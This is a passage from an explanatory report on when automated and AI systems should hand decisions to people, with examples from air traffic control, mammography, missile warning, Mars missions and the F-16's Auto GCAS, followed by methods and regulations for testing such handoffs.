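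There has been little visible progress since the audit. NASA agreed to review the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that apply to the lunar landers. In May 2026, NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon* still described the disagreement as open. The design review was due in August, according to New Space Economy, but neither NASA nor SpaceX appears to have announced a resolution.

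NASA could also use Blue Moon, the lander Blue Origin is building. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that the agency will wait for test results before choosing between Blue Moon and Starship. Choosing Blue Moon would not necessarily avoid the problem, because Blue Origin had not yet made its main decisions about manual control when the auditors reported.

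One compromise, modelled on Apollo, would have the software keep the lander upright and control its engines, while the crew could move the landing point or order a return to orbit. To satisfy NASA's standard, the crew would have to be able to choose any point the lander could reach, including one the software had rejected. Whether that would be wise depends on how often the software misjudges the ground, which nobody can measure until it has been used to land on the Moon.

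### Too far away to ask Earth

Starliner's crew could talk to the ground almost without delay. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, c, so a signal that has to cover a distance D takes a time

t = D / c

and an answer cannot arrive in less than 2t.

| Crew's location | Distance from Earth | One-way delay | Earliest possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
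| Mars at its closest | 55 million km | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Mars at its farthest | 400 million km | 22 minutes | 44 minutes |

The delay would deprive a crew landing on Mars of the quick help from Earth that Apollo 11's crew received. During their descent to the Moon, the computer displayed an alarm code that the astronauts did not recognise. It meant that the computer was overloaded and was dropping less important tasks. A specialist on Earth knew that the landing could continue, and the crew had their answer in less than half a minute. A spacecraft takes about seven minutes to descend from the top of the Martian atmosphere to the surface. With Mars at its farthest from Earth, a crew who asked the same question during that descent would have landed or crashed more than half an hour before the answer arrived.

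Because of the delay, controllers who saw a tank losing pressure would also be looking at readings up to 22 minutes old, and their command would take up to another 22 minutes to arrive. The command would have to suit the state of the tank up to 44 minutes after the reading that prompted it. About every two years, the Sun lies between Earth and Mars for a few days or weeks and can cut off contact.

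In the cost rule, q is the chance that the harm occurs while the machine waits for an answer. For a fault on Mars that kills within five minutes, q is 1, because a signal to Earth and back takes longer than that wherever Mars is in its orbit. Handing such a decision to Earth would be pointless even if the controllers never made a mistake, so urgent handoffs on Mars can only be between the software and the crew.

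Crews have time to consult Earth about slower problems. If a leak leaves them ten hours of air, they can wait 44 minutes for advice and still have more than nine hours to act on it. NASA's rules already make a similar distinction. Bayt allows some systems to depend on Earth if a failure would take a long time to do harm and the crew can return home in another spacecraft. Such a return is realistic near the Moon, where the journey takes days. From Mars it takes months, and a crew can start it only when the planets are suitably aligned.

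A Mars crew would therefore have to do much of the work that large teams of controllers now do for the space station. Four or six people cannot know everything those teams know, which is the main argument for giving them an AI adviser.

### What AI does for crews so far

Learned models have so far had mostly minor roles in crewed spaceflight. In 2018, the German astronaut Alexander Gerst tried out CIMON, a floating ball with a screen and a voice, on the International Space Station. Airbus built it with language software from IBM, and it could guide an astronaut through the steps of an experiment. In 2025, Chinese astronauts on the Tiangong station began using a language model called Wukong AI to answer questions about their work. Neither system flew the station, though a wrong answer from either could waste time or mislead the crew.

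In one experiment, researchers at Stanford University used a learned model to help plan routes for Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies around inside the International Space Station. The model generated a first route, and conventional software then refined it while enforcing the safety limits. Planning took 50 to 60 per cent less time on difficult routes. The arrangement is attractive because a bad first route wastes some computation but cannot by itself send the robot into a wall. It would be harder to apply to a medical diagnosis, where no conventional program can check whether the model's output is safe.

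Medical advice is probably the highest-stakes use that developers have tested. NASA and Google have built a prototype called the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant for crews who may have no doctor on board and no quick way to contact one. In 2025, three physicians, one of them also an astronaut, assessed it on three scenarios. They judged its evaluation and treatment plan 88 per cent likely to be correct for an ankle injury, 80 per cent for ear pain and 74 per cent for pain in the side. Three scenarios are far too few to establish its accuracy, and the physicians rated its answers to simulated cases, not the outcomes of real patients.

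Such an assistant would face a distribution shift from its first day in space, because medical models learn almost entirely from patients on Earth, and weightlessness moves fluid towards the head, weakens bones and alters how the heart works. Very few people have been ill in space, so there are not enough cases to retrain a model or check its calibration. The prototype ran on Google's cloud computers, but a version for Mars would have to be small enough to run on the spacecraft's own computers, and small language models have tended to report near-maximum confidence whether or not they are right.

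An astronaut with a short medical course would be less able to correct flawed advice than the doctors in the medical trials. Such advice misled even trained physicians, and the least experienced readers of mammograms followed false ratings most often. The astronaut would probably be more like those inexperienced readers than the experts.

For many illnesses, a crew could reduce this risk by waiting for advice from Earth. The medical officer could write down her own assessment, ask the assistant for its opinion and send the case to doctors on Earth. If the patient was stable, she could wait for their answer before starting any treatment that might do harm. She would have to act on the assistant's advice straight away only in an emergency, such as a severe allergic reaction, and crews could prepare for the most likely emergencies with fixed instructions that doctors had checked before launch.

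Engineers have also proposed assistants that diagnose faults in the spacecraft. Daphne, developed by researchers at Texas A&M University, compares the symptoms of a fault in the life-support system with a database of known problems and suggests causes and procedures. The researchers have tested it with volunteers, but only in simulated missions. Its advice is easier to check because it relies on known problems, but a Mars crew would need help most with a fault that nobody had foreseen.

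Letting a learned model control the flight path or life support of a crewed vehicle is still only a proposal. NASA's standard does not forbid it, but requires a way to limit the damage if critical software behaves dangerously, because engineers can rarely prove that complex software never will. A crew override could provide part of that protection if the crew had independent instruments and enough time to use it. The crew can override a medical or technical AI adviser simply by ignoring its advice, but when they are millions of kilometres from anyone else who could judge that advice, they may have no good reason to reject it.

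## How do the consequences of a confident error differ between the four fields?

A confident error is a wrong answer that a machine rates as very likely to be right, so the machine does not pass the case to a person. The consequences depend on the task as much as on the field. In air traffic control, a bad traffic forecast delays passengers, while a bad instruction to a pilot can kill them within minutes. The table therefore compares two tasks from each field.

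| Task | Time from error to harm | Can anyone undo the harm? | Lives at risk in one event | Safe default | When errors become visible | Does the person have independent evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning traffic flow | Hours | Mostly | Usually none | Keep flights on the ground | Daily | Partly, from other forecasts |
| Keeping aircraft apart | Seconds to minutes | No | Hundreds | None that lasts | Near misses often, collisions rarely | Partly, from pilots' reports |
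| Cancer screening | Months to years | Sometimes | One, but the error can recur | Ordinary double reading | Over about two years | Yes, if she reads the scan first |
| Emergency care | Minutes to hours | Sometimes | One, but the error can recur | Rarely any | Within days, if someone checks | Yes, from examining the patient |
| Missile warning | Minutes | No | Millions | Waiting, if enough weapons would survive an attack | In rare false alarms | Only if some sensor data bypass the software |
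| Missile interception | Seconds | No | A few to hundreds | None during an attack | Usually after firing | Rarely |
| Spaceflight, cruise | Hours to days | Often, by repair | The crew | A stable orbit or course | During the mission | Partly, from Earth |
| Spaceflight, landing | Seconds | No | The crew | Return to orbit, until the last seconds | On a handful of flights | Yes, through a window |

Most of these properties affect a term in the cost rule, under which a handoff is better when p − h > d/L. The machine's chance of error is p, the person's is h, the harm of a wrong decision is L and the cost of the handoff is d. If delay is dangerous, d/L equals w/L + q, where w is the cost of the person's time and q is the chance that the harm occurs while the machine waits.

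L is higher when more lives are at risk or the harm is irreversible. A short deadline raises q, and a safe default lowers it. Independent evidence lowers h in the cases the machine gets wrong. Nobody can measure p or h unless errors are visible, though visibility doesn't change any of these terms.

### The time left to correct an error

People usually have less time than the gap between error and harm suggests. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it. A car with speed v and braking deceleration a needs a stopping distance of

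s = v² / (2a)

At 100 miles per hour (about 45 metres per second) and with hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance s is about 125 metres. Without braking, the car would cover that distance in 2.8 seconds, so a driver who takes control when the car is 2 seconds from the wall cannot stop in time.

Errors in slower tasks can also become impossible to correct. A tumour can spread long before it causes symptoms, and a patient with sepsis can be past saving hours before she dies. In air traffic control, ground-based alerts give up to two minutes' warning, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European research partnership. In that time the controller has to choose an instruction and radio it to a crew, and the crew has to carry it out. The cockpit system TCAS gives pilots only seconds to respond, and a delayed response could cancel its protection, according to guidance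 quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation.

A safe default temporarily removes the deadline for a person to decide. Hobbs and colleagues mention cars that stop, aircraft that circle and spacecraft that stay in a safe orbit. Software that processes information can shut down, as the British flight-plan system did in August 2023. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that the failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million, but nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result.

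NATS (2023) argued that the software could not reject only the flight plan it failed to process, because the effect of doing so was unknown. But the review describes staff routinely correcting rejected plans by hand.

Missile interception has no safe default. Holding fire is right if the object on the radar is an airliner but may be fatal if it is a missile, and the crew have to choose before they can be sure which it is.

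### The cost rule in four tasks

The next table applies the rule to one task from each field to show which term decides each case. The percentages are invented, except for the q for missile warning, which comes from an earlier calculation.

| Decision the machine could hand over | p | h | p − h | w/L | q | Who should decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A conflict between aircraft, to a controller who has not been following the traffic | 0.1% | 0.5% | −0.4% | about 0 | 0.05% | Machine |
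| A low-risk mammogram, to a radiologist | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% | about 0 | Machine |
| A missile alarm, to officers with separate sensor data | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | about 0 | 0.005% | Officers |
| The last seconds of a Moon landing, to the crew | 2% | 1% | 1% | about 0 | 5% | Machine |

In the conflict between aircraft, whether the controller should decide depends mainly on h, her chance of being wrong. She has to work out the situation from scratch, which makes her more likely to be wrong than the machine. If she had been directing the traffic herself, h might be 0.02 per cent. Her advantage over the machine, 0.08 percentage points, would then exceed the 0.05 per cent risk from delay, and she should decide.

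For the mammogram, the deciding factor is the radiologist's time. The table is based on the assumption that one missed cancer is as bad as 5,000 extra readings, so w/L is 0.02 per cent. The radiologist is slightly better than the program on this scan, but not by enough to justify reading it. On a scan where p is 0.3 per cent and h is 0.2 per cent, her advantage is ten times as large and she should read it.

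For a missile alarm, handing the decision to officers helps only if they have evidence separate from the software's. If they see only a summary written by the software, h rises to about 1 per cent and the handoff gains nothing. Delay adds little risk in peacetime because it does harm only if the attack is real, which was true of about 1 conference in 20,000 (0.005 per cent) under the assumptions used earlier for the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. In a crisis, q could be much higher, especially if few weapons would survive a first strike.

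In the Moon landing, the crew are half as likely as the software to make an error, but they have a 5 per cent chance of acting too late, so the software should decide. Two minutes earlier, while the lander can still return to orbit, the chance of acting too late might be only 0.1 per cent, so the crew should decide.

Three of the four answers favour the machine, but each would change if people received the case earlier or with better information, or if the case were riskier. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point can determine the answer. Screening programmes can measure a difference that small, but nobody can for nuclear warnings or for a lander that has never flown.

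### Losses that statistics reveal

Suppose a program reads a million mammograms a year and wrongly clears 1 in 5,000. It misses 200 cancers a year. An update then doubles the rate, so it misses 400. Chance alone would rarely move the yearly total by more than about 30, so the hospitals could detect the change by counting. But many missed cancers come to light only over the next two years, and the harm continues until someone notices:

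extra harm before correction = extra harm per year × years until someone notices

In medicine, an error usually threatens one patient at a time, but it can be repeated in every hospital that uses the same program. With a delay of two years, the update causes 400 extra missed cancers.

Medical errors that each harm one patient can also add up without attracting much attention. *Error Reduction in Healthcare Through Team Training and Cultural Transformation* cites a 1999 US Institute of Medicine report, which estimated that preventable medical errors killed about 100,000 patients a year in the United States. People, not AI, made these errors. The deaths were spread across different hospitals, so no single event showed how many there were.

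Suppose that a missile-warning system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a nuclear war by mistake, and that the war would kill 100 million people. The average loss is 10,000 lives a year, although in almost every year nobody dies. If an update doubled the risk, the chance of 50 years without such a war would fall only from 99.5 to 99.0 per cent, so the record would hardly show the change unless the war happened.

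The average is also very uncertain. If the real chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss is 100 lives a year instead of 10,000. No peaceful record of realistic length could show which figure is right. A hospital can set its handoff threshold from data, but a government has to rely on safeguards that help whatever the true rate is, such as independent sensors and time to question a warning.

Near misses offer a partial solution because they let people learn from errors that killed nobody. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, write that the death rate among airline passengers has halved every decade. They attribute part of aviation's advantage over medicine to well-funded central bodies that support a safety culture and hold people accountable. For people to learn from an error, it has to reach someone who records it and can act on it. The false missile alarms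 were also near misses. They show how warning systems can report attacks that aren't happening, but not how the systems might miss a real attack or how often an alarm would lead to a launch.

Even a long record of ordinary cases may give no warning of a rare fault. NATS reported that its flight-plan software had processed more than 15 million plans over five years before a combination of waypoints caused it to stop.

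### The F-16 that takes control from its pilot

Handing decisions to people does not always matter most where errors kill. The strongest example is a fighter aircraft that takes control away from its pilot. In a tight turn, blood drains from the pilot's head, and he may lose consciousness within seconds. He can also become disoriented and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

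Cockpit warnings can help a distracted pilot, but *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) points out that they are useless if he has blacked out, because they rely on him to respond. The US Air Force had a working automatic system in the early 1990s but halted the programme. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes how Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision in 2003. The accident study he received left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. After adding the hours, Mapes found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated.

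The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on F-16s in 2014. It follows written rules and does not use machine learning. It works in four steps:

1. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety margin.
2. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to act.
3. If he does not, it waits until almost the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5g).
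4. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is on course to clear the ground.

The timing in the third step comes from a 1995 study in which test pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds, and began to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, engineers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. An alert pilot would already have acted by then. If he hasn't, he is probably unaware of the danger or unable to respond, so his chance of error, h, is close to 1, and the machine can act without detecting whether he is conscious.

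In May 2016, a student pilot in Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Spoken warnings sounded in the cockpit, and his instructor radioed him three times to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

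A radio call can save a pilot who has blacked out if it wakes him in time. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese pilot blacked out in December 2025 in an F-16 without a ground collision avoidance system. His aircraft fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before repeated calls from another pilot woke him and he recovered. The outcome depended on how long he was unconscious, which nobody could control.

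### Why the system seldom intervenes

The designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots can switch the system off. During development, one of them said that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots do so.

A calculation shows why the order makes sense. Suppose one version would prevent 95 of every 100 crashes and pilots always leave it on. A more sensitive version would prevent 99 when switched on, but pilots switch it off on a fifth of flights because it intervenes needlessly. If crashes are equally likely on all flights, the sensitive version prevents about 79 (0.8 × 99).

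Auto GCAS also leaves control with the pilot during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or when a system it depends on has failed. If it acted with a faulty navigation system, for instance, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This is a form of abstention, but the pilot keeps control rather than receiving it from the system. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery, start one manually, or choose smaller safety margins for flying low.

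In tests, the ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. In the latest count of real rescues, from December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Israel plans to install it on its F-16s.

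Counts differ because people disagree about what qualifies as a rescue. The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022) quotes an Air Force figure of 15 people, which appears to include three F-22 pilots. Lockheed Martin considered only one of the three F-22 incidents a definite rescue. If the Air Force still counts all three, the total is now at least 16. Some of these pilots might have recovered on their own, as the Taiwanese pilot did. The counts also come from the manufacturer and the main user, and they leave out crashes the system failed to prevent. Even so, the recorded details of the Arizona case make it hard to doubt that the system can save an unconscious pilot.

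### When higher stakes favour a handoff

The expected harm that a handoff avoids is pL − hL − d. Since d = w + qL, this equals

(p − h − q)L − w

The stakes, L, multiply the whole bracket, so higher stakes make a handoff more valuable when the bracket is positive and more harmful when it is negative. In the missile example, the bracket is 0.01 − 0.001 − 0.00005, or about 0.009, so a handoff that takes the officers a few minutes avoids harm equal to 0.9 per cent of a nuclear war.

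For an unconscious F-16 pilot, h is 1. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes, which would make p 0.02. The bracket is then −0.98 even if q is zero, so leaving the decision to the pilot would almost certainly kill him. Waiting for a person would also have been too dangerous for the Soyuz MS-10 crew, whose automatic escape worked.

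Handing a decision to a person matters most when an error would do great harm and someone who is more likely than the machine to be right still has time to act. If there is no such person, high stakes are a reason to let the machine act.

A machine should act without waiting for a person only if the harm from acting needlessly is small compared with the harm it prevents. A needless pull-up by Auto GCAS interrupts a flight for a few seconds, while a needless nuclear launch could kill millions and nobody could reverse it. Auto GCAS is therefore not a good precedent for automatic nuclear retaliation, although both have short deadlines.

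People can influence decisions that happen too fast for them if they act in advance. Test pilots in 1995 helped determine when today's F-16s take control. Automatic landing systems on airliners have stated limits, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots must not use them. This lets the crew take over before the approach, while they have time to prepare. Ong and colleagues contrast these systems with generative AI in medicine, which can give a confident wrong answer with no sign that it has reached its limits. They consider it an open question whether engineers can give it comparable limits.

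## How can a handoff be tested before lives depend on it?

Auto GCAS needs nothing from an unconscious pilot, so engineers could test it largely as a machine. Most handoffs also depend on the person who receives the case, and a test has to cover both. It has to measure four things:

1. the machine's error rate, p, which is the share of all cases where its own answer is wrong
2. the share of those errors that it hands over, s
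3. the share of the handed-over errors that the person corrects, r
4. the rate of needless handoffs

The first two require the system to record the answer it would have given on the cases it handed over. If nobody notices the errors it keeps, the share of all cases that end in an uncorrected machine error is

p(1 − sr)

Suppose a machine has an error rate of 1 per cent, hands over 90 per cent of its errors, and the person corrects 80 per cent of those. In 10,000 cases it makes 100 errors and hands over 90, and the person corrects 72. That leaves 28 errors, or 0.28 per cent. The machine kept 10 of them and the person failed to correct the other 18. The table shows how various changes would affect the result.

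| System | Machine errors | Handed over | Corrected | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 90 | 72 | 28 |
| Machine makes half as many errors | 50 | 45 | 36 | 14 |
| Machine keeps half as many of its errors | 100 | 95 | 76 | 24 |
| Person misses half as many errors | 100 | 90 | 81 | 19 |
| Machine makes half as many errors, but s falls to 70% and r to 60% | 50 | 35 | 21 | 29 |

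Halving the machine's error rate helps most if s and r stay the same. They may well fall, because developers tend to remove the obvious errors first, and people who rarely see an error pay less attention. In the last row, the machine makes half as many errors, but slightly more go uncorrected. A lower error rate alone therefore does not show that the system is safer.

The 28 errors exclude any that the person introduces. If the machine also hands over 500 cases it would have got right, and she gets 2 per cent of them wrong, she adds 10 errors and the total rises to 38. She also has to find the 90 cases that need her among the 590 handed over.

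### Why testing cannot prove a very low failure rate

If a system has a chance p of failing on each trial and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a handoff fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is 5 per cent when np is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. The 1,670 test recoveries by Auto GCAS support a rate below about 1 in 560, if they were varied enough to count as independent. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

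Aircraft need far more reliable software than that. Showing a rate below 1 failure in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion hours of testing, or 340 years of nonstop flight by 1,000 aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes a similar calculation for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure.

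Fixing faults as they appear does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target. Finding just the last fault would take about 340,000 years, because faults that rarely cause failures take a long time to find.

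Combining several fairly reliable programs may not produce a very reliable system, because the programs may fail on the same inputs. If three programs vote and each errs on one input in a million, two of them will err together on about 3 inputs in a trillion, provided that their errors are independent. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Any realistic test could miss rarer shared failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, 100 years of testing would probably reveal no shared failure, although the true rate was more than 300 times what an engineer who assumed independence would calculate.

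The errors of a machine and the person who checks it are seldom independent either, so a developer cannot estimate how often both will fail by multiplying error rates measured in separate tests. The British mammography readers missed far more of the program's errors when they could see its output.

The one exception to these long testing times is a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could reach the same target in about 1.3 years. A program that reads mammograms can likewise work through years of stored scans in days. A radiologist can't read scans that fast, so faster testing helps to measure p and s but not r.

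Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim on scientific grounds "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

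### Why updates weaken old evidence

A test result applies to one version of a system under one set of conditions. A system that handles 2,000 cases a day needs to run for 15 days without a failure to show that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If its developer updates it every week, no version will run for that long.

The old record still counts if the developer can show that an update left the relevant behaviour unchanged. If the system follows written rules, an engineer may be able to identify the changed lines and what they affect. Retraining a neural network adjusts many settings together, so correcting its handling of one kind of case can worsen its performance on another. Rerunning the old test cases will reveal some of these problems.

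Measuring only the tool's error rate will not show how an update affects people's ability to catch its errors. If controllers know that a tool misjudges aircraft in strong winds, they will check its advice on windy days. A new version might handle wind well but make mistakes near the edge of a sector, where controllers have not learned to check. The tool's error rate, p, could fall while people also correct a smaller share of its errors.

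The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, separates "learned" AI, which stops learning before release, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Every new version of a learned system has to go through safety assurance again. A learning system has no fixed version to test, so the FAA treats its assurance as a research problem. Developers of a learned system must consider in advance the full range of conditions the system will meet, because a change in traffic or equipment can undermine the safety evidence even if the software stays the same.

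### What each method can show

| Method | What it tests | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | The machine only | Its error rate, the share of errors it would hand over, and probable needless handoffs |
| Simulator with planted errors | Person and machine together | The share of errors the person corrects |
| False images in baggage screening | The person, during real work | Vigilance |
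| Staged release | Person and machine together | All four measures, if failures are common enough |
| Monitoring in use | Person and machine together, if records include the final outcome | Changes in all four measures |
| Structured safety argument | Neither directly | Nothing new, but it exposes gaps in the evidence |

In shadow operation, as in Project Bluebird's planned trial, the machine only records what it would do, so its mistakes harm nobody. It also encounters unusual cases that a simulator's designer might not have imagined. If the machine and a controller choose different headings for an aircraft, either could be wrong or both could be safe, so experts have to review the disagreements. Mistakes that the machine and the controller share may go unnoticed.

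In shadow operation, the machine also never hands a case to a person. The controller directs the traffic throughout, so her decisions can't show how well she would take over from the machine.

Simulators can fill that gap. People work with the machine until they trust it about as much as they would in practice, and then it makes a planted error. Some errors should come with a handoff and others as confident answers, since people may correct the first kind and overlook the second. The planted errors are best taken from shadow operation, because errors that engineers invent may be easier to spot than the machine's own. A hospital could use the same method to find out whether its doctors catch bad advice, while the FDA's rules on software cover only whether doctors are able to review it.

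The main difficulty is deciding how often to plant an error. If people correct about 80 per cent of errors, testers need about 60 planted errors to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points. Suppose the real machine errs on 1 case in 1,000 and an operator handles 200 cases per shift. At that rate, testers need 300 simulated shifts to collect 60 errors. Planting one error in every shift cuts this to 60 shifts, but operators who see an error every shift will probably be more alert than they would be at work, so the test will overstate the share of errors they correct.

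Airports can test security screeners during real work. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Whether the screener reports the threat or misses it, the machine then shows her that it was false, and her managers can track her detection rate over time. She also sees threats more often, which probably helps her stay alert. The method does not test any software that detects threats automatically, and screeners may learn to recognise repeated pictures.

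A hospital could test the handoff from AI to radiologist by adding old scans to the radiologist's queue, each with a cancer that the AI program had missed. No patient would be waiting for the result. This method suits tasks where someone can cancel a wrong response before it does harm. A false aircraft on a live radar screen could lead a controller to direct a real one into danger. In 1979, bomber crews went to their aircraft after simulated missiles appeared on live screens at NORAD.

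Staged release begins with a few sites or low-risk tasks and expands if the results are good. People use the machine for real cases under their ordinary workload. After n cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, so the next m cases could have up to 3m/n failures on average. After 1,000 cases without a failure, a stage of 2,000 cases could have 6 failures, while a stage of 100,000 could have 300. This is a good reason to expand gradually and to decide in advance what results each stage must produce. *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reported in October that 23 House Democrats had asked Congress's auditors to review how the FAA was deploying the tool, SMART.

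The FAA recommends gaining experience with AI in functions whose failure would have minor effects, and in experimental aircraft and small drones. This can expose design mistakes at low risk, but a drone's remote operator faces different handoffs from an airline crew. Early flights without people on board, such as Dragon's cargo flights before Crew Dragon, test the automation more than the crew's part in a handoff.

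Monitoring continues the measurements after release. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect declining performance, changes in the data and misuse. Errors are hardest to count in the cases the machine decides itself, because no one looks at those cases. In the earlier example, the machine gets about 1 in 1,000 of them wrong, so an auditor who checked 100 at random each day would find an error about every ten days. Hospitals could use such checks, but many errors in air traffic control would do harm before the auditor reached them.

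A separate program can also check the machine's output as it runs and switch to a simpler backup if the output crosses a set limit. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assesses this approach, called run-time assurance, among others, and concludes that using machine learning in safety-critical aircraft systems will still require significant advances in assurance and certification. The FAA wants researchers to explain why a backup that can guarantee safe performance is not the main system. A developer might answer that the backup is slow or inefficient, but would still need evidence that it is safe.

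A structured safety argument breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Suppose a company claims that controllers will resolve any conflict its AI agent hands over. This depends on three smaller claims: the agent recognises the conflicts it can't solve, it raises the alert at least 90 seconds before the aircraft come too close, and a controller who has not been directing the traffic finds a solution within those 90 seconds. Shadow operation could support the claims about the agent, but testing the claim about the controller requires real controllers in a simulator. Without that test, a reviewer can see that the claim lacks evidence. The company seeking approval usually writes the argument, so the reviewer also has to look for missing claims.

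The FAA and NASA are exploring arguments based on three properties: intent (the specification describes what people need), correctness (the system meets the specification) and innocuity (anything else the system does is harmless). The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to establish for AI, because developers may not be able to identify everything a learned system could do wrong.

### How aviation regulators assess AI

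EASA sorts AI into four levels by its relationship with the people who use it. The right-hand column adds what a test of the handoff would have to show.

| Level | What the AI does | What a test would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Nothing, as there is no handoff |
| 1 | Assists people with information or decisions | People notice bad advice |
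| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | People intervene correctly and in time |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | The system stays safe when nobody can take over quickly |

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, still pending then, will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that covers it, including operations where the human user is remote or absent, and invited comments until 12 August.

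EASA recognises that testing the machine alone is not enough. In its paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, it warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and asks whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Only tests of the person and machine together can answer that. But the paper gives no target for how often people must correct the machine.

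One of EASA's principles could even weaken the evidence. EASA suggests that an AI tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This is reasonable when an engineer repeats a calculation by another method. But if a busy person only looks over the answer, the exemption depends on how often that person corrects errors, which nobody has measured. The regulator could ask for a test with planted errors before granting the exemption.

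The FAA's roadmap concentrates on testing the machine. Engineers certify conventional software by tracing each part of a program back to a written requirement. They can't do this for the thousands of numerical settings in a neural network, so the FAA proposes extensive stress tests of the AI component, then further tests of the system and the whole aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* adds that high accuracy is not enough for certification. Developers also have to establish a model's limits and where its confidence drops, and a good handoff rule depends on this information.

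The roadmap leaves problems between people and automation to existing human-factors rules, unless AI introduces new risks. Those rules draw on long experience with pilots and autopilots. The danger is that separate teams will test the AI and the cockpit, and neither will measure how often pilots correct the AI's errors.

In 2024 the FAA thought that regulators might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems between 2027 and 2029. It does not appear to have updated its roadmap since, and both agencies were still developing guidance in July 2026. The roadmap deals mainly with aircraft and excludes AI that makes more efficient use of airspace, so it does not cover SMART, the learned system that now advises traffic managers at all 22 en route centres. The FAA promised a separate strategy for its wider uses of AI.
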